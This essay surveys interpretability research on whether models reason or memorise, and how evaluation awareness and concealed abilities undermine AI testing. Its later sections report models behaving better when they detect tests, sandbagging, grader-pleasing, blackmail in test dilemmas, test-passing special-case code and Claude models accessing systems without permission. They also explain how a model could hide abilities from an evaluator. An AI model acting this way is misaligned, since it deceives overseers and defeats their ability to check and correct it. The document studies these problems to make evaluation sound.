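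The two multiplying machines agree on all 8,100 products, so no question can tell them apart, but a small change inside each one can. Suppose an engineer changes the lookup table's entry for 47 × 86 from 4,042 to 4,043. Only that answer changes. In the machine that runs long multiplication, she changes the result it uses for a 7 in the first number and a 6 in the second from 42 to 43. The answer to 47 × 86 again becomes 4,043, but 323 other answers change too, and she could have listed all 324 in advance. For example, 17 × 16 becomes 273 instead of 272.

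Researchers do much the same with neural networks:

1. They find a candidate mechanism by looking for parts whose activity follows some feature of the question.
2. They change it. They may switch the parts off, which they call *ablation*, or overwrite their activity with activity recorded on another question, which they call *patching*.
3. They check that the answers change as the candidate mechanism predicts, and that unrelated answers stay the same.

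The engineer knew what each part of her machines did, but nobody labels the parts of a trained network. Finding a candidate mechanism can therefore take months.

### A network that stopped reciting

The most complete example is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), where Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a tiny one-layer transformer to add two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more, so 60 + 70 gives 17. There are 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. A table of all the answers would take about 89,000 bits, and the network has more than 200,000 weights, so its size doesn't rule out storing such a table.

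The model soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the rest, as if it had only memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

The new questions show that the network no longer depended on stored answers, but not what it was doing instead. By taking it apart, Nanda and colleagues found a method that no school teaches:

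1. Turn each number into an angle. The number a becomes 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number, and the network represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. Add the angles for a and b, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching formula for the sine. Because 113 steps make a whole number of turns, 130 and 17 land on the same point, and the wrapping takes care of itself.
3. For each possible answer c, turn back by the angle for c and take the cosine. The result is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
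4. Do this for several values of k, add up the results and choose the c with the highest total.

The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single value would make the correct answer hard to pick out. With k = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 on the sum above, while the correct answer, 17, scores 1. The scores are close because the two answers are eight apart, and eight steps of 14 come to 112, just short of a full turn. But with k = 35, the answer 25 scores −0.99. If all five values count equally, 25 totals about 1.4 and 17 totals 5.

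To test this account, the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network's calculations, and its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, it improved slightly. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons (its simple processing units) with the formulas they had inferred, and its accuracy stayed the same.

Knowing the final method let the researchers look for it in earlier versions of the network. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its answers to the training questions increasingly depended on those frequencies, although its test results hardly changed. It then lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new questions jumped only at that point. For thousands of passes, an external test would have detected only memorisation, even though a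 general method was already forming.

The network replaced its memorised answers with a general method because training penalised large weights, and the general method required less total weight than memorisation. Networks trained without this penalty or something similar never switched to the general method.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that only two families of mechanism matter on this task, one that memorises and one that generalises. But a network can generalise in more than one way. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Zhong and colleagues in which transformers learned this kind of addition by one of two methods, "Clock" and "Pizza". You can't tell from a correct answer to a new question which method produced it.

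### Arithmetic by many small rules

Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else, and their methods are less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, including two versions of Llama 3, on short problems such as 226 − 68. The models had to answer without writing out steps. The researchers replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and noted which replacements shifted the answer. In the smaller Llama, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of performance on these problems. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons.

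Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and made the numbers in that range more likely as answers. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. The neurons' effects add up to produce the answer. If one rule makes results from 150 to 180 more likely and another does the same for results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both, and other rules can decide between them. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", which is different from both a table of sums and the column method that children learn.

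They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons for one type of rule. They then gave the model 100 problems that the rule applied to and 100 that it didn't, all of which it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy fell further on the problems that the rule applied to, by an average of 29 points from about 95%. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of unrelated ones.

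Training snapshots are public for one of the four models, Pythia-6.9B. The earliest snapshot that could do arithmetic well already used the rules, which then developed gradually. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method, so this model seems to have learned differently from the small network that grokked.

On average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, the opposite of what we would expect if it failed where it had run out of rules. On the problems it got wrong, the rules gave the correct answer slightly less support. A tester therefore can't count on finding a clear boundary beyond which a system of this kind stops working.

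The results cover numbers up to about 1,000, which these models process as single units. A model that processes one digit at a time might well add differently. The researchers also defined the types of rule themselves, so they could have missed a pattern that people don't find natural. About 9% of the important neurons fit none of these types.

### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied similar methods to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for the model that replaces many of its neurons with *features*, units that correspond to a recognisable concept more often than neurons do. They traced how the features affected one another on a particular question, then tested the result by changing activity in the original model.

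When Claude added 36 and 59, one feature on the path that found the last digit became active for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and it favoured answers ending in 5. This is a memorised fact, like an entry in an addition table.

Claude also used the same feature in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. If Claude had just remembered the article's date, swapping the feature should not have changed the last digit this way. The stored fact was part of a method that covers many dates and sums.

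Claude's explanation was that it had carried the 1. The researchers traced the answer it had given in that same conversation and again found separate paths for the sum's rough size and its last digit, so the explanation did not match how Claude had computed that sum. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do them as training adjusts its weights, so its explanation can differ from its method. Anthropic compares this to people not knowing how their own brains work.

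Another question tested whether Claude could combine two facts. It completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have learned a direct association between the two cities.

The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features recorded from a similar question about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento", although the question still mentioned Dallas.

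The swap is strong evidence that Claude can work out a capital from an intermediate state. But the trace also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step method and the shortcut both contributed to the answer. The swap doesn't measure how much each contributes when nobody interferes.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mixture in a model that other researchers had trained to please an automatic grader with supposed odd preferences. The model had practised satisfying some preferences, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but had only read about others, such as a liking for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features for the grader's preferences cut the chance of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. Nobody had trained the model to write these verses, so it had evidently learned a general strategy of pleasing the grader. With chocolate, most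 of the effect came from direct links to recipes, which look more like a drilled habit. The general strategy still played a part, because suppressing it changed the model's suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables.

A medical example is closer to how a hospital might use a model. The researchers described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the question never named it. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested decreased appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem. An unstated diagnosis had therefore influenced the answer. But these were textbook symptoms, so the trace doesn't show how Claude would handle a patient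 with more ambiguous ones.

### Trace an answer to its training data

Researchers can also ask which training documents made an answer more likely. *Influence functions* estimate each document's effect from the trained model's weights. Measuring the effect directly would require removing the document, retraining the model and comparing the results, which is impractical for millions of documents.

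Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, and ranked five million training documents by their influence on each answer. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found it there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one.

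For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps, but in documents that ranked below the top 500. The documents that ranked highly often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For questions about the slope of a line, they included code that divides the difference in height by the difference in horizontal position. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that had different numbers. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern.

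This is what we would expect if the models had learned a procedure from many examples. But the five million documents were only a sample of the training data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample, which would support the opposite conclusion. They think this unlikely for sums as simple as (7 − 4) × 7, and the relevance of the highest-ranked documents supports their view. They also ignored the later stage of training on instructions. Because they chose kinds of problem that the models could already solve at least 80% of the time, we can learn little from the study about harder problems, where a model might be more likely to rely on memorized text.

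### Remove the weights that recitation needs

If recitation and reasoning depend on different weights, removing the weights for one should leave the other mostly intact. Researchers at the company Goodfire tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025).

Merullo and colleagues' method depends on how much a model's errors grow when its weights are changed slightly in a particular direction. If the model uses a mechanism for many kinds of text, disturbing it will increase the errors on all of them, and so raise the average error. Disturbing the weights behind one memorised passage may ruin the model's recall of that passage but will hardly affect the average. They therefore kept the directions with the largest average effect and removed the rest from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data.

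| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logic problems | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the relevant text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recitation | 3–16% |

Before the change, the model recited nearly all the memorised test passages perfectly. Afterwards, it recited 3.4% of the passages from its training data and 16.1% of a set of historical quotations. The researchers had not used the quotations to choose which layers to change, so the change had affected something that many memorised texts share. It also affected rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy on questions about who runs a company fell by 78%, while accuracy on questions about a country's largest city hardly changed.

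The separation wasn't clean, as the edited model was somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers also warn that the memorised passages may come back with further training. A preserved logic score needs careful interpretation too, because when only two answers are possible, faulty reasoning will often produce the right one. In one of the researchers' examples, the original model got a true-or-false expression wrong and the edited model got it right, but both wrongly worked out "False or not True" as true. The edited model reached the correct answer only because it had earlier joined the two halves of the expression with "and" where the original used "or".

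The large loss in arithmetic in the Goodfire study, where arithmetic behaved more like recitation, seems to conflict with Ruis and colleagues' finding that their models drew on general procedures for mathematics. A problem about sheep suggests how both could be right. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly got 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to make 220 instead of 260. It still chose the right operations but could no longer do the last one reliably. Ruis and colleagues measured influence on the whole written solution, which includes the choice of operations as well as the sums.

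Memorised facts and general methods can therefore contribute to the same answer, in proportions that vary by task. The same model may recite a quotation, work out which quantities to add, and add them with a collection of small rules. A finding about one task is a poor guide to the others. Even within a single task, researchers may need to examine each step separately.

Merullo and colleagues leave open why arithmetic suffered. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that few other tasks use. Removing rarely used weights would damage either one. Nikankin and colleagues' rules suggest a third possibility, since a rule that applies only to results between 150 and 180 is neither a memorised sum nor a general mechanism for arithmetic.

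### The same picture from different networks

Unlike most of these studies, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) had a second system with the same behaviour to compare. It used small networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour. Running a network on every position produces a picture that shows everything the network can do.

One of their networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked for the program to vary. The researchers trained a second network with the same structure to copy the skull, using the standard method of reducing its errors step by step. The two pictures look identical.

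The networks were very different inside. The bred network used the same information for both sides of the face, and had separate parts for features such as the mouth. The trained network built its picture from an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the face matched only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while similar changes to the trained network just distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured", because it splits up information that belongs together, and "entangled", because it mixes information that should be separate.

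*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point in general terms, that two networks can match in everything we observe and still respond differently to an intervention. Under Block's psychologism, such a difference could matter to intelligence even if nobody ever changed either network. Kumar and colleagues have the more practical worry that a badly organised model may be harder to improve or adapt when a developer changes its weights through further training.

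Their experiment supports that worry for small networks that draw pictures, but their evidence about language models is much weaker. They report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers all three times it was asked, but got the total wrong every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. This suggests that it didn't use one general method for both. But three attempts at each question are very few, and the researchers accept that such signs become harder to find in larger models.

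The comparison with recitation is also imperfect. Kumar and colleagues liken the trained network to someone who has memorised many products and the bred one to someone who understands multiplication. But both networks calculate every colour from the pixel's position, rather than looking it up in a table. The trained network lacks a single part that it can reuse wherever the same pattern occurs.

### What inspection can miss

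Even when we look inside a model, several mechanisms may fit the evidence equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether the evidence could ever single out one explanation, a question statisticians call *identifiability*.

A researcher who looks inside a model can find more than one method that would explain its output. Suppose a network has to report whether exactly one of two switches is on. It could check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". If the network contains units that match all four of these descriptions, the researcher could find either method in it. Further interventions might show which units the output depends on, but if it depends on all of them, both methods would remain partly correct descriptions of how the network works.

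A successful intervention can also change a model's answer without showing how the model produced it, just as cutting the power to a calculator doesn't show how it multiplies. Barez and colleagues warn that changing a behaviour is much easier than identifying the mechanism behind it. In the better experiments, researchers therefore predict a particular new answer, such as Sacramento or 1998, that random damage would be very unlikely to produce.

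Many studies use a *probe* instead of intervening in the model. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a piece of information from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also fail because the information is somewhere else or in a form that the probe can't read. Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer to a sum reliably only at the final position of the text, from the sixteenth layer onwards. A researcher who had stopped at the tenth layer might have concluded that the model never worked out the answer before writing it. In the network that grokked, a probe designed to detect activity that rises steadily with the size of a number would have found very little, because the network stored numbers as points on circles.

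Most of the mechanism in large models is still unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and their published examples are the successes. Even those explanations cover a small part of what the model was doing. The tracing method also takes as given how the model moves information from one word to another, so it can miss mechanisms that depend on that movement. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, dates from October 2024 and has since been replaced by much more capable models.

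All these methods also require access to a model's weights or activations, and many require permission to change them. Companies rarely give outsiders either kind of access, and safety auditors often complain about this. Someone who can only send questions to a chatbot has to rely on its developer's account of what is inside.

Two people could agree about what every neuron in a model does and still disagree about whether it reasons, because they could differ on which mechanisms count as reasoning. For example, Nikankin and colleagues call the rules they found "memorized" and contrast them with a robust algorithm. But the rules also produce correct answers to sums the model may never have seen, which a model that only recited stored answers could not do.

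They could agree more easily about where the mechanism is likely to fail. If a model adds by combining rules for numbers up to 1,000, a buyer who needs it to add larger numbers has good reason to test those separately.

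## Allow for a model that acts differently when tested

A buyer who tests a model by having it add large numbers assumes that it will add them the same way after the test. Tests that use fresh questions, altered questions or edited reasoning depend on the same assumption, which is false if the model detects signs of a test and acts differently because of them.

When a model may act differently under test, its correct answers are better evidence than its wrong ones, because it can't fake an ability it doesn't have. If it correctly multiplies random twenty-digit numbers without a calculator, it has a compact method for doing so, even if it has detected the test. Faking a lack of ability is much easier, and Turing expected a machine in his imitation game to get sums wrong on purpose. A wrong answer to an altered question may therefore come from a model that recites or from one that deliberately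 answers wrong.

Tests of conduct are the most vulnerable to a model that acts differently when tested. Nearly any model can refuse a dangerous request, so a refusal during a test shows only that the model can refuse, not that it would do so outside the test. The model may have learned to behave well in general, or only in situations that resemble a test. If it learned only the latter, its good conduct, like a recited answer, may not extend to situations nobody prepared it for.

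### What good behaviour under test can prove

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls a model *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries any information about whether it is being tested. The signal might be a phrase in the instructions or the format of the questions. The model doesn't have to know what a test is. A model that is careful only with neatly formatted questions and a model that behaves well in order to pass are both evaluation-aware, and nobody could tell them apart during the test.

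His main theorem is about *policies*, rules that fix how a model acts in every situation. It has three assumptions:

1. The tester sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The possible policies include some that respond to the signal.
3. Two of the possible policies act alike in every tested situation but differently in some others.

Any given test record is then equally likely under both policies, so no record can be evidence for one over the other. Santos-Grueiro calls this *normative indistinguishability* when the policies differ in how well they follow the standards the tester cares about. A perfect score only narrows the possibilities to the policies that would have earned it, and some of those may behave badly outside the test.

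The third assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. Moore's theorem also guarantees that some such alternative exists for any finite experiment. Real training may be very unlikely to produce one, but evaluation awareness makes it more likely, because a model trained on material that resembles the tests can easily learn such a policy. Evaluation awareness also undermines random sampling, because any limit on the error rate then holds only for questions that come with the same signs of a test.

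Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in every test but only half the time in ordinary use. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. In 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed nine times and the second eight. In 100,000 runs under ordinary conditions, the first failed 24 times and the second 48,381. Even a million more tests with guardrails would not have revealed this difference, but a few without them would have. Santos-Grueiro also showed that a small language model can learn to switch policies when it sees an explicit sign of testing, though this doesn't tell us how often ordinary training produces such a model.

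He also proves a limit on how far behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use. If V is the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour, and I is the information, measured in nats, that the signal carries about which situation the model is in, then V ≤ √(2I). Suppose tests and ordinary use are equally common, and all the cues together amount to one hint that is right 55% of the time. The hint carries about 0.005 nats, so the rate of any behaviour can differ by at most about 10 percentage points. If the hint is always right, the limit allows any difference. Testers can therefore make their results more trustworthy by making tests look like ordinary use. To calculate the limit for a real model, though, they would have to know every cue it can pick up, including ones they haven't noticed.

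### An evaluator that sees less than the model

A test also depends on what the tester can perceive. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes every system, including the evaluator, by the inputs it can tell apart. A system's *partition* sorts all possible inputs into groups, with two inputs in the same group if the system can't distinguish them. A system with a finer partition draws more distinctions.

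Mahran's example uses 20 worked solutions, one with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning for each final answer from 0 to 9. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it can't tell apart two solutions with the same answer. It sends the model a solution, and the model passes if it sends back one that looks the same to the evaluator. Mahran calls this an *echo test*. A stricter evaluator also reads the reasoning and can tell all 20 solutions apart.

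| Model | Passes when the evaluator reads only answers | Passes when the evaluator also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reads answers and reasoning, and cooperates | 20 | 20 |
| Reads both, but always replies with valid reasoning | 20 | 10 |
| Reads only answers, and always replies with valid reasoning | 20 | 10 |
| As above, but also takes every 8 for a 3 | 18 | 9 |

The last model can't distinguish a 3 from an 8, so it has to give the same reply to both. No reply matches both, so it can't hide its weakness. The second model can distinguish them, but it can easily hide this by ignoring the difference. The stricter evaluator lets the cooperative model prove that it reads the reasoning, but the model that conceals this ability still gets exactly the same results as the model that lacks it.

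Mahran proves in general that a model can pass any test the evaluator can grade if it can tell apart everything the evaluator can and every question has an acceptable reply. Such a model can also behave exactly like a system that can tell fewer things apart. Mahran also proves that if a model can't tell two questions apart and they have no acceptable reply in common, it must fail at least one when the evaluator asks both. Passing both therefore shows that the model distinguishes them, but a failure doesn't show that it can't unless we assume that it tried.

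An evaluator that looks for suspicious failures to detect concealment can flag the wrong model. In the example, the evaluator that reads only answers would flag the model that confuses 3 and 8, which is genuinely weak, and clear the one that conceals its ability to read reasoning. Mahran recommends including genuinely weak models in any trial of a method for detecting concealment, to measure how often the method wrongly flags them.

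These results cover only the ability to tell inputs apart, which most skills require but which isn't enough for them. A program that copies its input passes every echo test without understanding anything. The proofs also assume that the model carries nothing over from one question to the next and always gives the same reply to the same input. A model that replies at random has at most a one in four chance of passing a pair of questions it can't distinguish. Asking both questions five times cuts that to less than one in 1,000. A bigger practical problem is that the evaluator must ask every question to guarantee finding every blind spot, which is impossible when testing a language model.

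The claim that concealment is undetectable also depends on the model imitating a weaker system perfectly. Mahran proves that a suitable policy exists, but not that a real model could find it or carry it out. The model would have to know which mistakes the weaker system makes, and it may well get some of them wrong. From those errors, the tester would learn only that the model differs from that particular system. The tester would also need a good idea of how honest weak models behave before calling the difference concealment.

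### Signs of a test in real models

Awareness of being tested has already made at least one important set of tests unreliable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful conduct. The rate of misconduct fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

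The true rate in ordinary use could be higher, because the change only partly removed the model's recognition of the tests. It could also be lower, because altering a model's activations may disturb its behaviour in other ways. The experiment is still strong evidence that the perfect score depended partly on this recognition.

Developers have since tried to make their tests more realistic. In January 2026 Anthropic released a new version of Petri, its tool for automated audits, with better measures against evaluation awareness. But testers may find it harder to notice when those measures fail. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The update also says that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of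 GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings don't measure evaluation awareness directly, but they make it more likely that a model could recognise a test without writing about it.

Signs of a test can also be misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. People usually worry that a model will behave better when tested, but a model that takes more liberties in what looks like a simulation is also dangerous, because its actions may affect real systems.

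### Train on the test or on the reasons

Developers can cause a model to act differently in tests than in ordinary use if they train it on cases that resemble the tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared this with other kinds of training. Their tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI working on its own could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They used models whose pre-training had finished before Anthropic described these scenarios publicly, so the pre-training data couldn't have included those descriptions.

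The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that turned down the unethical option. They also tried responses that explained the ethical reasons for turning it down. In a much smaller set, the users faced the dilemmas rather than the AI. They asked for advice, and Claude gave careful answers based on its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

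| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows look equally good on the tests, but separate audits of their conduct in other situations found a difference. Training on cases like the tests hardly improved the audit results, while the model trained on giving advice did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

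The advice worked only when its quality was high. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The benefit therefore depended on the reasoning in the examples as well as on the training looking different from the test.

In another experiment, training on both documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A model might learn to recite the constitution without following it, so Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on different sets of documents. The models that remembered the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about values and committed less blackmail. This suggests that the models had absorbed some of what they could recite, although a correlation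 between models can't show how much.

Other findings suggest that a model's conduct depends on surface features. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when researchers asked what "you" think instead of what Claude thinks. Some of the good conduct was evidently tied to a character called Claude, which the model didn't always play.

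Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, was more pessimistic than Kutasov and colleagues had been in May. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported more encouraging results in August 2026, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in multi-turn audits.

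These results can all be true, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure, and Lindsey was concerned with a model's character as a whole. They all share a limit, though, because a separate audit is still a test, and a model that recognises audits could do well on it too. An audit is better evidence than the original test because it covers different situations, but Santos-Grueiro's theorem still applies to it.

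### Whether an auditor has to look inside

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send questions to a model can't examine it rigorously. They wanted auditors to have access to the model's weights, its activations, and information about how the developer trained it. The Sonnet 4.5 case supports their argument, since Anthropic needed to change the model's activations to discover that its tests had stopped working.

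Mahran discusses another experiment that requires access to the weights. In 2025 Cameron Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. The noise lowered the scores of models that hadn't been told to underperform, but it often raised the scores of models that had, and the improvement was significant in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The noise probably disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the ability. Tice and colleagues warn that the effect may be weaker on harder tasks, where the ability itself may be fragile. Mahran's proof doesn't rule out this kind of detection, because the proof applies to an unchanged model and the noise changes the model.

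The best objection to Casper and colleagues is that inside access doesn't remove the problem. A probe can miss distinctions, just as an evaluator that reads only final answers does. Santos-Grueiro adds that researchers still can't show that an internal feature represents good conduct in general rather than only in tests. According to a course syllabus from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, Nanda thinks interpretability will never reliably catch a deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several. These limits are a good reason not to rely on internal evidence alone, but such evidence is still useful because a method that misses some deceptive models can catch others that pass every test.

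Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) think that testers could learn much more from behaviour than they do now. In *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, they imagine two AI agents that each change a faulty program so that it passes all its tests. One writes special code for the failing cases, in effect adding a small lookup table, while the other repairs the underlying fault. Both get the same score, but a tester who examined their changes could tell them apart.

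Cherep and colleagues say that a score fails to *identify* a property if two agents can have the same score but differ in that property. A good behavioural test must therefore give different results whenever the property differs. In another of their examples, a customer service agent gets good ratings by offering everyone an immediate refund. A tester could expose this by varying the complaints and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

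This describes what a good test would achieve but doesn't guarantee that one exists. If an agent recognises the test and does everything an honest agent would do, studying its actions more closely won't help. Cherep and colleagues don't discuss that possibility. Their best defence comes from Mahran, who shows that extra records limit what a model can hide. Suppose a model controls its written explanation but can't alter a log of the files it opened. If the tester compares the two, the model can get away with lying only about things the log doesn't show. An agent that has to keep a long series of actions consistent with such a log has far more to get right than one that gives a single answer.

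A more cautious position is that behaviour can show what a model can do but rarely what it can't. Mahran quotes Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, who wrote in 2024 that evaluations "can establish lower bounds on AI capabilities" but not upper ones. Some critics doubt even the lower bounds, because people are quick to see intelligence in machines. They would count good performance as evidence of a mental ability only if there were a theoretical reason to expect it. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, puts their rule in terms of probabilities and finds that it would absurdly make failing a task evidence that a system has the feature that theory requires. Rushing sets aside models that deceive their testers, but deception threatens his conclusion less than it might seem to, since a model can hide an ability by pretending but can't gain one that way.

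Tests can't reliably set an upper bound on a model's abilities if the model may not be cooperating. A developer who argues that a model can't help anyone make a weapon because it failed every relevant test is assuming that the model tried. The storage limit that rules out a table of ten-digit products applies whether or not the model cooperates, but there is no similar calculation for most dangerous abilities, because nobody knows how little storage they need.

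Developers can make the assumption safer by training a copy of the model on a few good answers before testing it. Mahran cites work by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, who found in 2024 that a little of this training often restored abilities that researchers had taught models to hide. If the copy still fails, the model is less likely to be hiding the ability, though the training may not have been enough. An outside auditor would need the developer's permission to do this.
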